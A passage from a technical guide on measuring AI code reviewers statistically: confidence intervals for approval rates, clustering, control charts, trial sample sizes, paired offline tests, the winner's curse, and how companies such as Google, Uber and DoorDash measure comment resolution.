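A small team can use the effective sample size in Wilson's formula. If the 40 ratings in the first example came from 8 developers with 5 ratings each, they would count as about 22 independent ratings, and the interval would widen from 60–86% to 54–88%.

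No standard value of ρ exists for code review ratings, and values elsewhere vary widely. Qiu (2026) estimated ρ for two benchmarks in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. ρ was 0.74 for maths problems made from the same template, but typically 0.037 for coding tasks from the same repository. Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test and raised it by 10% on another.

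### Resampling whole developers

The design effect formula above works when developers give similar numbers of ratings. When a few developers give most of them, resampling is more reliable. This method, the cluster bootstrap, imitates the luck of which developers happened to rate that week:

1. List everyone who rated a comment, with all of their ratings.
2. Draw names from the list at random until there are as many draws as names on it. The same name can come up more than once.
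3. Pool all the ratings of the developers drawn, counting a developer's ratings twice if the name came up twice, and compute the approval rate.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In the earlier example, 10 very active raters gave half of the 1,000 ratings and approved much less often than the other 250 developers. Treating the 1,000 ratings as independent gives an interval of 62% to 68%. Resampling developers with replacement gives a wider interval, roughly 61% to 71%, because the approval rate changes a lot depending on whether the very active raters are drawn 5 times or 15.

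If only authors rate comments, resampling developers also accounts for clustering by pull request, since each pull request belongs to one author. If reviewers rate too, a cautious team can compute one interval by resampling developers and another by resampling pull requests, then report the wider one.

Resampling doesn't work well with few clusters. In Qiu's tests on sets of 100 maths problems, a 95% interval from resampling contained the true score 97% of the time when the problems came from 50 templates, but only 85% when they came from 10. With 40 coding tasks from two repositories, it contained the true score 53% of the time. Estimating the correlation ρ from earlier data and widening the ordinary interval worked better, giving intervals that contained the true score at least 93% of the time for the same kinds of score. A team with only 8 raters a week could estimate ρ from several months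 of ratings instead of relying on that week's.

### Comparing two weeks

The margin on the difference between two weeks is larger than the margin on either week, because both rates contain chance error:

margin = 1.96 × √[q₁(1 − q₁)/n₁ + q₂(1 − q₂)/n₂]

At an approval rate of about 75%, the margin is 19 points with 40 ratings a week and 2.4 points with 2,500. The drop from 30 to 27 thumbs up at the start of this section was 7.5 points, so it is almost no evidence of whether the AI reviewer got worse. For counts this small, the formula also gives margins that are slightly too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simulation that draws plausible underlying rates for each week and measures the spread of the differences.

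Checking whether two weeks' intervals overlap, a common shortcut, can miss a real difference. Suppose the approval rate rises from 75% to 78%, with 2,500 ratings in each week. The intervals, 73.3–76.7% and 76.3–79.6%, overlap slightly, but the 3-point rise is larger than the 2.3-point margin of error for the difference.

Clustering could change that conclusion. With the earlier design effect of 1.8, the margin on the difference grows to about 3.2 points, and a 3-point rise is no longer clear evidence. But that margin may be too wide if the same people rate in both weeks. A strict developer lowers both rates, so some of that effect cancels out when the team subtracts one rate from the other. If the same 500 developers each gave 5 ratings in both weeks and kept the same habits, the margin would be about 2.1 points. Resampling accounts for this overlap if the team draws one set of developers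 and uses it to recalculate both weeks' rates.

These margins apply to changes that have already happened. Deciding in advance how many ratings a comparison needs requires a power calculation, which the next section covers.

### False alarms and control charts

A team that checks the approval rate every week will eventually find a "significant" change even if the true rate hasn't changed. At the 95% level, each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so weekly checks produce an average of 2.6 false alarms a year. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%.

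Control charts, which factories have used since the 1920s, reduce false alarms by setting wider limits. The team plots each week's rate around the long-run average, q̄, and investigates if a point falls more than three standard errors away:

limits = q̄ ± 3 × √[q̄(1 − q̄)/n]

With an average of 75% and 2,500 ratings a week, the limits are 72.4% and 77.6%. If the underlying approval rate is stable, the weekly rate should fall outside them by chance about once in seven years. In a holiday week with 400 ratings, the limits widen to 68.5% and 81.5%. *The I′-chart* (Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed, 2026) gives a similar example from a Danish children's diabetes clinic. Average blood sugar seemed to jump in April 2020, when the clinic saw far fewer patients than usual during the first month of lockdown. With limits adjusted for the smaller number of patients, the April average was within the normal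 range.

With thousands of ratings a week, the limits can be too narrow, because clustering and changes in the mix of code move the rate more than independent chance would. A correction by the statistician David Laney compares the rate's week-to-week movement with the movement that chance alone would produce. Arafah (2022) used it in *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan*.

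Suppose six weekly rates, each from 2,500 ratings, are 74%, 76.5%, 75%, 73%, 76% and 75.5%. The average change from one week to the next is 1.9 points. Dividing this by the standard error (0.87 points) and then by 1.128, a constant that converts average changes into standard deviations, gives 1.95. The limits should therefore be 1.95 times as far from the average as on the ordinary chart, at about 70% and 80%. A week at 72% would trigger an alarm on the ordinary chart but not on the corrected one. The design effect of 1.8 would widen the limits by a factor of only 1.34, so something besides developers rating more than once, such as a changing mix of code, is probably affecting this team's rate.

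The example uses six weeks to keep the arithmetic short, but Anhøj and colleagues warn that limits based on fewer than about 20 to 25 points are less reliable. A team that changes its model every month may never have 20 comparable weeks. Such a team could take the correction factor from older data and recalculate only the average after each change.

### Small, lasting changes

Wide limits make a chart slow to detect small changes. If the underlying rate falls from 75% to 73%, the observed rate in a week with 2,500 ratings has only about a one-in-four chance of falling below the ordinary limit of 72.4%.

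One remedy is to add a second rule for runs of points on the same side of the average. *Closing the Fluid Gap*, a project on intravenous fluids at three hospital sites, counted a run of eight as a signal if there was a plausible explanation for the change. In a stable process, any given eight consecutive points have a 1 in 128 chance of all falling on the same side.

Another option is to combine each week with the ones before it. In an exponentially weighted moving average, each new point might be 20% of this week's rate plus 80% of the previous point. This smooths out much of the noise, so the limits can be about a third as wide, or 74.1% to 75.9% in this example. After three weeks at 73%, the average would be 74.0%, just below the lower limit. But in Arafah's comparison on Jordan's weekly infection rates, Laney's chart usually detected changes sooner than the moving average did, probably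 because infection rates moved much more sharply than an approval rate normally would.

Small teams may do best to pool ratings from several weeks. Four weeks of 40 ratings give 160, which cuts the margin of error from about 13 points to 7, but the team has to wait a month for the result. The team should add up the ratings instead of averaging the weekly percentages. If developers approve of 10 out of 10 comments in one week and 45 out of 90 in the next, the pooled rate is 55%, while the average of the weekly percentages is 75%. The team should also compare blocks of weeks that don't overlap, because four-week rates calculated one week apart share most of their data.

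### Intervals for continuous checking

A team that can't wait for a fixed date may check the approval rate every morning after launching a new model and plan to stop the trial as soon as the result looks clear. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a single sample size chosen in advance. Repeated checks make it more likely that a result will look clear by chance, and if the team stops the trial then, it won't collect the data that could correct the mistake.

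A confidence sequence solves this with a series of intervals, one after each new rating. The chance that all of them contain the underlying rate is at least 95%, so the team can look as often as it likes and stop whenever it wants. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a simple formula, which for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings becomes:

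q ± 0.85 × √{[ln ln(2n) + 3.84] / n}

After 2,500 ratings, the margin is 4.2 points, compared with 1.7 for the ordinary interval. After 40 ratings, it is 31 points, too wide to be much use. Howard and colleagues recommend this version only where a simple formula is essential. Their better methods need a computer, but the intervals they produce are at most twice as wide as the ordinary one across a very wide range of sample sizes.

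Confidence sequences suit questions such as "Has the new model's approval rate since launch been above 70%?" A control chart is better for spotting a sudden drop, because a confidence sequence estimates the average since the start, and one bad week hardly moves that average after a year of good ratings. The formula above also treats ratings as independent, so clustering makes its intervals too narrow as estimates for developers in general.

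### Changes in the mix

A real change in the approval rate doesn't have to mean that the AI reviewer's comments got better or worse. In this invented example, developers like its comments on Python code more than those on C++:

| | Python | C++ | Overall | With a fixed 80:20 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 80% of 2,000 | 60% of 500 | 76% | 76% |
| Week 2 | 80% of 1,250 | 60% of 1,250 | 70% | 76% |
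| Week 3 | 78% of 2,400 | 58% of 100 | 77% | 74% |

The overall rate falls by 6 points in week 2, far more than the margin, because developers rated more C++ comments. They approved of each language's comments as often as before. In week 3 the overall rate is higher than in week 1, although approval has fallen by 2 points for both languages.

Reporting the rate for each language shows what happened. If the team also wants a single figure, it can use a fixed mix of 80% Python and 20% C++, as in the last column. The fixed-mix rate is somewhat less precise when a group is small. In week 3, the 100 C++ ratings get 20% of the weight, so the margin on the fixed-mix rate is 2.3 points, compared with 1.6 for the overall rate.

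Changes in the mix of teams or comment types can cause the same problem, but a change in comment types may result from a change to the AI reviewer. When Google suppressed comments linked to 17 guidelines, the approval rate rose although the remaining comments were no better. Developers still got a better tool, and holding the mix of comment types fixed would have hidden that benefit. A fixed mix makes more sense for factors outside the AI reviewer's control, such as which teams are busy. For comment types, the team should report the approval rate both with and without a fixed mix.

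A technical change can unintentionally shift the mix of comments. Vijayvergiya and colleagues describe how Google's model, when searching for possible comments, first took the most likely option at each step. When Google changed it to keep several candidates, the share of comments citing the ten most common guidelines fell from 80% to 41%. One guideline still accounted for 9.9% of all comments. If developers rate those comments as often as others, a fall in that guideline's approval from 80% to 40% would lower the overall rate by about 4 points.

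Changes in the mix of languages and comment types can also look like clustering. Qiu grouped problems from a maths benchmark by subject and difficulty, and the design effect formula seemed to fit the results well. But when every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulty, the ordinary intervals contained the true score 99% of the time. A team should therefore separate ratings by language and comment type before estimating how much one developer's ratings resemble each other.

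Dividing the ratings into many groups brings back the problem of false alarms. Checking 10 groups every week at the 95% level would produce an average of 26 a year. It is better to choose a few groups in advance, use control-chart limits for each, and pool several weeks for any group with few ratings.

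## How many cases a choice between models needs

A team considering a new model for its AI reviewer can run a live trial or an offline test. In a live trial, the team randomly assigns each developer one of the two models and compares the ratings. In an offline test, it runs both models on stored pull requests and scores the comments without posting them. An offline test can't annoy developers, but someone has to judge which comments are correct. Microsoft's experimentation team treats the two as successive stages, because offline evaluation measures accuracy but not how people react to a product.

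### Live trials

Google's 2023 trial of AutoCommenter is a good example of how to design the comparison, although it compared having the tool with not having it rather than comparing two models. Vijayvergiya and colleagues assigned developers to groups using the last few digits of a hash of their email addresses. A hash is a scrambled number that is always the same for the same input, so developers couldn't choose or switch groups. The researchers checked that the groups were similar in size, seniority, tenure, programming languages and business units. They also confirmed that the outcomes they planned to measure hadn't differed between the groups before the trial.

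The total length of reviews, the time developers actively spent on them, and the number of rounds between author and reviewer showed no statistically significant change. Coding speed improved slightly, but this is weak evidence of a benefit because, with four independent outcomes, there is a 19% chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

Google concluded that the tool did no harm and released it to everyone. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how large a slowdown the trial might have missed. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a slowdown in a randomised trial at Meta of a tool that suggests code changes in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers who saw the suggestions took more than 5% longer.

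To compare two models, a team can give one to each group. Both groups then have comments to rate, which Google's control group didn't.

Comparing ratings before and after a switch is easier than running a randomised trial, but less reliable. Atlassian reports that when it replaced GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 3.5, the share of its AI reviewer's comments that were followed by a code change stayed steady. At another time, that share fell from about 40% to 33% when the company extended the reviewer to all its internal repositories. If both changes had happened in the same month, the company might have attributed the drop to the new model. In a randomised trial, the extension would have affected both groups equally.

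Randomisation doesn't correct the ratings themselves. A model that writes more persuasively can still get a higher approval rate with less accurate comments.

### Calculating the sample size

Before starting a trial, the team should decide how small a gap it wants to detect. The trial's power is the chance that it detects a gap of that size if one exists. A common target is 80% power with a 5% significance level. At that level, a trial of two equally good models would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time.

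As in the comparison of two weeks, the standard error of the difference is √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}, where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true approval rates and n is the number of independent ratings each model gets. The observed difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would fall short half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting the gap equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives:

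n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / gap²

Detecting a rise from 75% to 80% takes 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.16)/0.05², or about 1,090 ratings per model. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of ratings.

These figures assume that the team cares about approval itself. If it cares about correctness instead, it needs more ratings, because rating errors make the difference in approval smaller than the difference in correctness. If ratings have a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.70, a rise in correctness from 75% to 80% raises approval only from 71.25% to 74%. Detecting that takes about 4,100 ratings per model, nearly four times as many.

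The table converts these numbers into posted comments, assuming a 10% feedback rate and an even split between the models. The last two columns show how long the trial would take at Uber's volume of 25,000 comments a week and for a team that posts 1,000 a week.

| Gap to detect, starting from 75% | Ratings per model | Posted comments per model | At 25,000 comments a week | At 1,000 comments a week |
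|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points of approval | 250 | 2,500 | 1–2 days | 5 weeks |
| 5 points of approval | 1,090 | 10,900 | 6 days | 22 weeks |
| 5 points of correctness | 4,100 | 41,000 | 3.3 weeks | 1.6 years |
| 2 points of approval | 7,150 | 71,500 | 5.7 weeks | 2.8 years |

The smaller team can detect only large gaps between the two models, because smaller gaps take a longer trial to detect, and newer models will probably have replaced both candidates before it ends. Even a company of Uber's size should run a trial for at least a week, so that it covers every working day.

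A trial that is too small can also mislead a team when it detects a real improvement. If the true gap is 5 points, a trial with 250 ratings per model has only a 27% chance of detecting it. The observed gap must exceed 7.3 points to be statistically significant, so any trial that detects the improvement will overstate it.

GitHub accepted a slower model after a 6% rise in positive feedback, but it doesn't give a sample size or confidence interval for the rise, or say whether the 6% is in percentage points or relative to the old rate. If 75% of ratings were positive before, detecting a 6-point rise would take about 740 ratings per model, and detecting a 6% relative rise would take about 1,360. Copilot reviews so many pull requests that GitHub probably had far more ratings than that. A smaller company that saw the same rise in a few hundred ratings would have much less reason to trust it.

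### Assigning developers or pull requests

Because one developer's ratings tend to be similar, a trial that assigns each developer to one model needs more ratings than the table shows. Running the trial longer only partly makes up for this, since it mostly collects more ratings from the same people. With 200 developers per model and a within-developer correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size cannot exceed 200/0.2, or 1,000 per model, however long the trial lasts. That is slightly too few to detect a 5-point gap.

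Assigning each pull request to a model at random avoids most of this problem. Every developer then rates both models, so a strict developer lowers both approval rates. However, a developer who gets several bad comments from one model may then rate the other more harshly. Assigning each developer to a single model avoids this, and is also better for outcomes such as coding speed, which can't be tied to a single pull request.

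Running a trial with the same model in both groups is a useful check on the whole setup. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar test, comparing two samples from one model, and also sets in advance how far apart two results can be and still count as equivalent.

A team that wants to switch to a cheaper model without losing much quality could decide in advance to accept a drop of up to 2 percentage points in approval rate. It would then switch only if the whole confidence interval for the difference (cheaper model minus current model) is above −2. If both models really have a 75% approval rate, the team needs about 7,360 ratings per model for an 80% chance of meeting this condition. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a very small trial would almost always fail to find one.

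### Scoring both models on the same cases

An offline test can use far fewer cases because both models can review the same code. This removes the noise added when one model gets easier pull requests than the other.

Suppose the cases are known bugs, and each model either finds a bug or misses it. Bugs that both models find, or that both miss, don't help to show which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the cases where the models differ. If d is the share of such cases, the number of cases needed for 80% power is approximately:

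n = 7.85 × d / gap²

If both models review the same bugs and their results differ on 20% of them, detecting a 5-point gap takes 7.85 × 0.20/0.05², or about 630 bugs. Testing each model on a separate set would take 1,090 bugs per model, or 2,180 in total.

In a typical result from such a test, the new model alone finds 79 of the 630 bugs and the old model alone finds 47. The test statistic is the difference divided by the square root of the total:

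(79 − 47) / √(79 + 47) = 2.85

This is above 1.96, so the difference is significant. The gap is 32/630, or 5.1 points.

The saving depends on how often the models' results differ. If they differed on only 10% of bugs, about 310 bugs would be enough. If the models' successes were unrelated, their results would differ on 35% of bugs and the test would need about 1,090, as many as each of the separate sets.

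Two models can realistically differ on 20% of cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on common benchmarks and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy. At 75% accuracy the variance is 0.19, which corresponds to models that differ on about 19% of cases.

The share of comments that are correct is harder to compare in pairs, because two AI reviewers rarely post the same comments. The team can instead calculate each model's share for each pull request and take the difference. The formula then uses the variance of these differences in place of d. If their standard deviation is 30 percentage points, detecting a 5-point gap takes 7.85 × 0.30²/0.05², or about 280 pull requests. The team also has to decide how to score a pull request on which one model posts no comments.

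### Repeated runs and the 1,000-question rule

A model can find a bug on one run and miss it on the next. Wang found that this run-to-run noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, and averaging several runs per case reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models at about 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant with unpaired scores, 8 points with paired scores, and 2 to 4 points with paired scores averaged over many runs.

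Five runs on the same bug count as one case, so the team should average their results before comparing the models. It also shouldn't combine the bugs found across the five runs into one score if developers will see the comments from only one run.

Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point gap takes 969. The example's assumptions give a variance of 1/12 for the paired differences, but the calculation mistakenly uses 1/9. With the correct variance, detecting the gap takes about 730 questions.

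A target of 1,000 cases may be too small for code review. Miller's example uses continuous scores between 0 and 1 with no run-to-run noise, whereas a bug is either found or missed. If two models differ on 20% of bugs, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 1,740 bugs.

The software library *evalci* (2026) handles paired and clustered comparisons, so a team needn't program the tests itself. The methods are all decades old.

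### Why stored thumbs make a poor test

Developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of an old model's comments don't directly test a new model, because the new model will write different comments. This is true even if a company already has thousands of ratings.

In an invented example, the old model posted 200 comments on a set of pull requests. Developers rated them all and gave 150, or 75%, a thumbs up. The new model posted 200 comments on the same code. Of these, 80 made the same point as an old comment, and 70 of those 80 old comments had a thumbs up. The new model's other 120 comments made new points and have no rating.

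| Treatment of the 120 new comments | New model's approval rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as bad | 35% |
| Leave them out | 87.5% |
| Count them as good | 95% |

The old model's rate is 75%, so which model scores higher depends on the rule. Leaving out the new comments doesn't make the comparison fair, because the resulting 87.5% covers only points that both models made, and the old model's approval rate on those points is also 87.5%. Any difference between the models comes from the comments that don't match, and the stored ratings can't show whether the new ones are any good.

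The team also needs a rule for deciding when two comments match. A rule that requires similar wording will miss some comments that make the same point, while one that requires only the same line of code may give a false comment the thumbs-up that developers gave to a true one.

Models often find different problems. *AACR-Bench* (2026), a code review benchmark, had people check comments generated by several models. Only 11 of the valid comments came from as many as three models, while a significant portion came from just one.

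Even carefully prepared lists of bugs have large gaps. Zhang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 50 pull requests with 136 known issues. They found another 41 concerns that weren't on the list, each raised by at least three independent families of tools. Many were real bugs, including an off-by-one error that 10 tools had caught. Reporting one of these bugs lowered a tool's measured precision.

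For this reason, *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), another study of AI code review, doesn't report precision. It measures only how many of the known problems each reviewer finds. This avoids penalising reviewers for finding new problems, but it also lets them post any number of false comments without losing points.

### What Graphite and Uber do with old ratings

Graphite sells an AI reviewer called Diamond and tests it on comments from its own pull requests. *How Graphite builds reliable AI code review at scale*, a case study by Braintrust, which supplies Graphite's evaluation software, describes separate collections of comments with thumbs up, comments with thumbs down, and comments that developers accepted or didn't. One automatic score measures whether Diamond's new comments fall on the expected lines, another measures how similar they are in meaning to the earlier ones,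 and a third records the thumbs as 1 or 0.

The similarity score is useful for checking that a technical change hasn't accidentally altered Diamond's comments. It is much less useful for deciding whether a new model is better, because a model that found a more serious bug on another line would score badly.

Graphite also uses its stored data to choose models for specific filters, and old ratings are better suited to this. If a filter only decides whether to post a comment that another model has written, both candidate models can judge the same old comments, so no new comments need labels. This makes the comparison fairer than one between models that write comments, although the ratings still contain errors and cover only comments that passed the previous filters.

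Uber reuses thumbs-down ratings for benchmarking. Roy Choudhary and colleagues write that files with negatively rated comments make clear benchmark cases, because future versions should avoid repeating those comments. These cases can show when a model repeats a known mistake. But a model that posts nothing would pass every case, and so would one that replaces each old mistake with a new one. Some of the rejected comments were probably correct, so a better model might fail a case by repeating a valid point.

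### Judging the new comments

The solution is to judge whatever each new model adds. Search engine researchers have long had the same problem, because a new system can find relevant documents that nobody has assessed. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the ranking of systems on four search benchmarks with 11 systems each. They took one family of systems at a time and treated any document that only that family had found as irrelevant. This put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order. Judging the extra documents corrected all 19, but that result was guaranteed because the correct order came from those same judgements.

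At JPMorganChase, where the researchers work, 65–80% of the judgements needed to evaluate a new search system already existed. A code review team will probably be able to reuse a smaller share, because AI reviewers' findings overlap little.

The delivery company DoorDash built DashBench, a benchmark that reruns AI reviewers on 105 stored pull requests. Some were harmless, and others were later reverted or needed urgent fixes. DoorDash had the code's authors annotate possible findings, rather than using thumbs ratings or acceptance as the correct answers. It compared their annotations with the original findings and a language model's verdicts, and rechecked the evidence by hand where the three disagreed. Engineers had often missed valid problems or accepted weak claims.

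Across ten combinations of models, DashBench identified 832 distinct real problems. Two of the combinations show why the share of correct comments isn't enough to choose a model:

| | Findings | Real findings | Share that are real | Cost per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production reviewer, several stages | 611 | 504 | 82% | $3.91 |
| GPT-5.5, single stage | 200 | 164 | 82% | $0.75 |

The production reviewer found three times as many real problems at five times the cost, so a team should compare the number of correct comments per pull request as well as the approval rate.

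DoorDash plans to add new cases continuously and retire old ones. This takes more work than reusing thumbs ratings, but the team needs to label only findings it hasn't seen before.

### The winner's curse

Comparing many models creates another problem, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The highest score is usually an overestimate, because it reflects luck as well as the model's quality.

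Suppose eight models all have a true approval rate of 75%, and each gets 300 independent ratings. The standard error of each score is √(0.75 × 0.25/300), or 2.5 points. The highest of eight random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard errors above the mean, so the best score will be about 78.6%. The worst will be about as far below 75%, so the best and worst scores will differ by about 7 points even though all the models have the same true approval rate.

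The overestimate grows with the number of models:

| Equally good models, 300 ratings each | Average overestimate for the top scorer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 points |
| 4 | 2.6 points |
| 8 | 3.6 points |
| 20 | 4.7 points |

If the models really do differ, the winner deserves some of its lead. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much. In its simplest form, with fresh data for each round of selection, it is:

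overestimate = (1 − h²) × spread of scores × k

Here h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the models, the spread is the standard deviation of the scores, and k is 1.42 for eight models. If real differences and chance each have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, h² is 0.5 and the spread is 3.5 points. The top scorer would be about 5 points above the average, and half of that lead would be due to chance.

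Public benchmarks have the same problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. In its snapshot of 173 models, two tied for first place at 79.2%, which the paper estimates was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The overestimate is smaller than in the invented example partly because all the models attempt the same tasks, so an easy set raises every score.

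Xu and colleagues also tested their correction on 14 benchmarks. They used half the tasks to rank the models and the other half to measure how good the top model was. The top model's score on the first half was wrong by an average of 2.38 points. The correction, which repeatedly resamples the tasks and ranks the models again, reduced the average error to 0.73 points.

### A fresh confirmation set

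The simplest protection is to test the best of the eight models again, comparing it with the current model on new ratings or new pull requests. The team should estimate the improvement from this second result alone, because combining it with the first would bring back some of the luck from the first.

The confirmation set has to be large enough to detect the gap that matters. In the example, the first round uses 8 × 300 = 2,400 ratings, and a second round that can detect a 5-point gap uses another 2,180. Uber could collect them all in about two weeks. A team that gets 100 ratings a week would need almost a year, so it would do better to choose a candidate offline and use developer ratings only for the final comparison.

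A confirmation set loses some of its value each time a team reuses it. If the team keeps testing winners on it until one passes, that model may have passed by luck. Teams that test new models every month therefore need a steady supply of new cases.

### How large published test sets are

The formula for paired tests also gives the smallest gap that a set of a given size can detect with 80% power. The table assumes yes-or-no scores, independent cases and models that differ on 20% of cases.

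| Test set | Cases | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Offline set in CodeReviewBench (Zhang and colleagues) | 136 issues | 11 points |
| HalluJudge (Tantithamthavorn and colleagues) | 143 comments | 10 points |
| *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025) | 601 review tasks | 5 points |
| DashBench (DoorDash) | 832 problems | 4 points |

The real limits are probably higher for some of these sets. DashBench's 832 problems come from 105 pull requests, so they aren't independent. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40–60% too small. A team that planned a test using such standard errors would need roughly three to six times as many cases as it expected.

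Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report a recall of 0.85 for HalluJudge's best combination of model and prompt and 0.81 for the next best. If these are averages over all 143 comments, the difference is about six comments, far too few to show that one combination is better than the other. The winning prompt costs about 50% more to run. It also came first with the other model, but that isn't independent confirmation because the comments were the same. The 143 comments are enough to show that the best combination beats the worst, which had a recall of 0.64.

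Only 32 of the comments were hallucinations, so catching one more or one fewer changes the measured detection rate by about 3 percentage points. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for sets this small. They note that the usual interval formulas require a simple average, which an F1 score isn't, and that resampling also works poorly with so few cases.

Even a very large set doesn't separate every pair of tools. Zhang and colleagues also measured how developers responded to AI reviewers on hundreds of thousands of public pull requests. The typical tool's F1 score was accurate to about 1 point, yet 26 of 66 pairs of tools had overlapping intervals. A direct test may separate some of those pairs, but others are probably so close that a team should choose by price or speed.

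### Uber's 4.5-point lead

Uber chose its models using a curated set of commits with known issues. The best combination used Claude Sonnet 4 to write comments and o4-mini-high to grade them. Its F1 score was 4.5 points higher than that of the runner-up, which used GPT-4.1 as the grader instead. Roy Choudhary and colleagues don't give the size of the set.

The formula for paired tests doesn't fit F1 exactly, but it gives a rough idea of how many issues Uber would have needed. If the two combinations differed on 20% of issues, detecting a 4.5-point gap would take about 780 issues. They shared a writer, so they may have differed on only 10%, in which case about 390 would be enough. If the set had 100 issues, the lead could easily be due to chance.

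The lead is also probably an overestimate, because Uber picked the highest of at least seven scores. If a combination found real bugs that weren't on the list, those findings would have lowered its precision.

With no other information, the top scorer was still Uber's best choice, and the runner-up was so similar that a mistake would have done little harm. But Uber says it keeps testing newer models in the same way and adopts whichever has the highest F1 score. Over several rounds, some of those switches could bring no improvement. The company already runs randomised tests of other changes, and it gets enough feedback to check a 5-point gain in approval in about a week.

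## Comparing ratings with what developers do to the code

A developer who fixes the problem a comment describes probably believed the comment. A team can look for fixes after every posted comment, including those nobody rates, so a resolution rate avoids most of the selection bias in an approval rate. The resolution rate has its own errors, because each company looks for a different sign that the problem was fixed.

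The published rates range from below 40% to 78%. Cursor reported the highest rate, for its own AI reviewer, Bugbot, in Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*.

| Where | A comment counts as resolved if | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Vijayvergiya and colleagues) | It has vanished from the merged code, with a correction based on a hand check | About 40% |
| Atlassian (Tantithamthavorn and colleagues) | Developers change the commented lines and resolve the issue in the next commit (saved set of edits) | 38.7% |
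| Uber (Roy Choudhary and colleagues) | Five new reviews of the final code all fail to raise it again | 65% |
| Cursor (Zhao) | A language model judges that the merged code addresses it | 78% |
| Public GitHub projects (Cynthia and colleagues) | Someone marks its discussion thread as resolved | 71% |
| Beko (*Automated Code Review In Practice*) | The code's author labels it "Resolved" | 73.8% |

### Changed lines at Google and Atlassian

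Vijayvergiya and colleagues tracked the lines under AutoCommenter's comments through later versions of each pull request. About 50% of the comments had disappeared from the code by the time developers merged it. A comment can disappear without a fix, because the developer may have deleted the function or rewritten it for another reason. The researchers inspected 40 of the comments that disappeared and found a fix in 80% of them, so they estimated that developers resolve about 40% of all comments (0.5 × 0.8).

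A sample of 40 cases gives an imprecise estimate. The Wilson interval for 32 out of 40 is 65% to 89%, and half of that is 33% to 45%. The share of comments that led to a fix without a rating, estimated earlier at about 30%, could therefore be from 23% to 35%.

The estimate also assumes that no surviving comment led to a fix. But a developer can solve a problem by adding a check above the flagged line without changing the line itself. If that happened for 10% of the surviving comments, the resolution rate would be 45% instead of 40%. A team that repeats Google's calculation should inspect some comments from both groups.

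Line tracking works badly when an AI reviewer puts its comments on the wrong lines. Of the 22,326 comments collected for *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, 19,549 came from a tool that reviews a whole file and typically posts its findings on the last line of the final changed block. Tracking that line would miss most fixes elsewhere in the file.

Atlassian's definition requires both a changed line and a resolved issue, but Tantithamthavorn and colleagues don't explain how they confirmed that the issue was resolved. If they mainly relied on the changed line, they would count an unrelated edit as a resolution and miss a fix that arrived two commits later.

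The evaluation lasted a year and covered more than 1,900 code repositories, but its headline figures come only from 10 to 15 July 2025. During that period, developers resolved 38.7% of the AI reviewer's comments and 44.45% of human reviewers' comments. If the AI reviewer commented at its average rate for the year, about 1,000 comments a week, its figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

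The small gap doesn't mean that the AI reviewer is nearly as accurate as a person. Human reviewers may comment only to ask a question or praise the code, which gives the author nothing to change. Atlassian also filters the AI reviewer's comments with a model trained to predict resolution, and human comments don't go through this filter.

### Repeat reviews at Uber

Uber checks whether its AI reviewer still has the same complaint about the finished code:

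1. Take the final version of the pull request.
2. Run the AI reviewer on it five times.
3. Compare the meaning of the new comments with that of the original comment.
4. Count the original as addressed if none of the five runs produced a similar comment, with an adjustment for deleted code.

Roy Choudhary and colleagues explain that a single run of the AI reviewer might miss a problem that is still there or report one that the developer has already fixed. Running it five times makes the first error less likely. If the reviewer notices a remaining problem on half of its runs, it has a 3% chance of missing the problem all five times. But the extra runs make the second error more likely, because one mistaken report is enough to mark a fixed problem as unaddressed. If each run has a 5% chance of a mistaken report, the chance of at least one in five runs is 23%.

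Uber's method can also count a false comment as addressed when nobody acted on it, because a model may report a nonexistent bug on one run and not report it again.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI reviewer posts 1,000 comments and 700 are correct. Developers fix 420 of the correct ones and ignore everything else. On each new run, the AI reviewer has a 60% chance of repeating a correct comment that developers ignored, and a 20% chance of repeating a false one. The method then counts these as addressed:

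| Comments | Number | Chance that five runs all miss it | Counted as addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and fixed | 420 | Taken as 100% | 420 |
| Correct and ignored | 280 | 1% | 3 |
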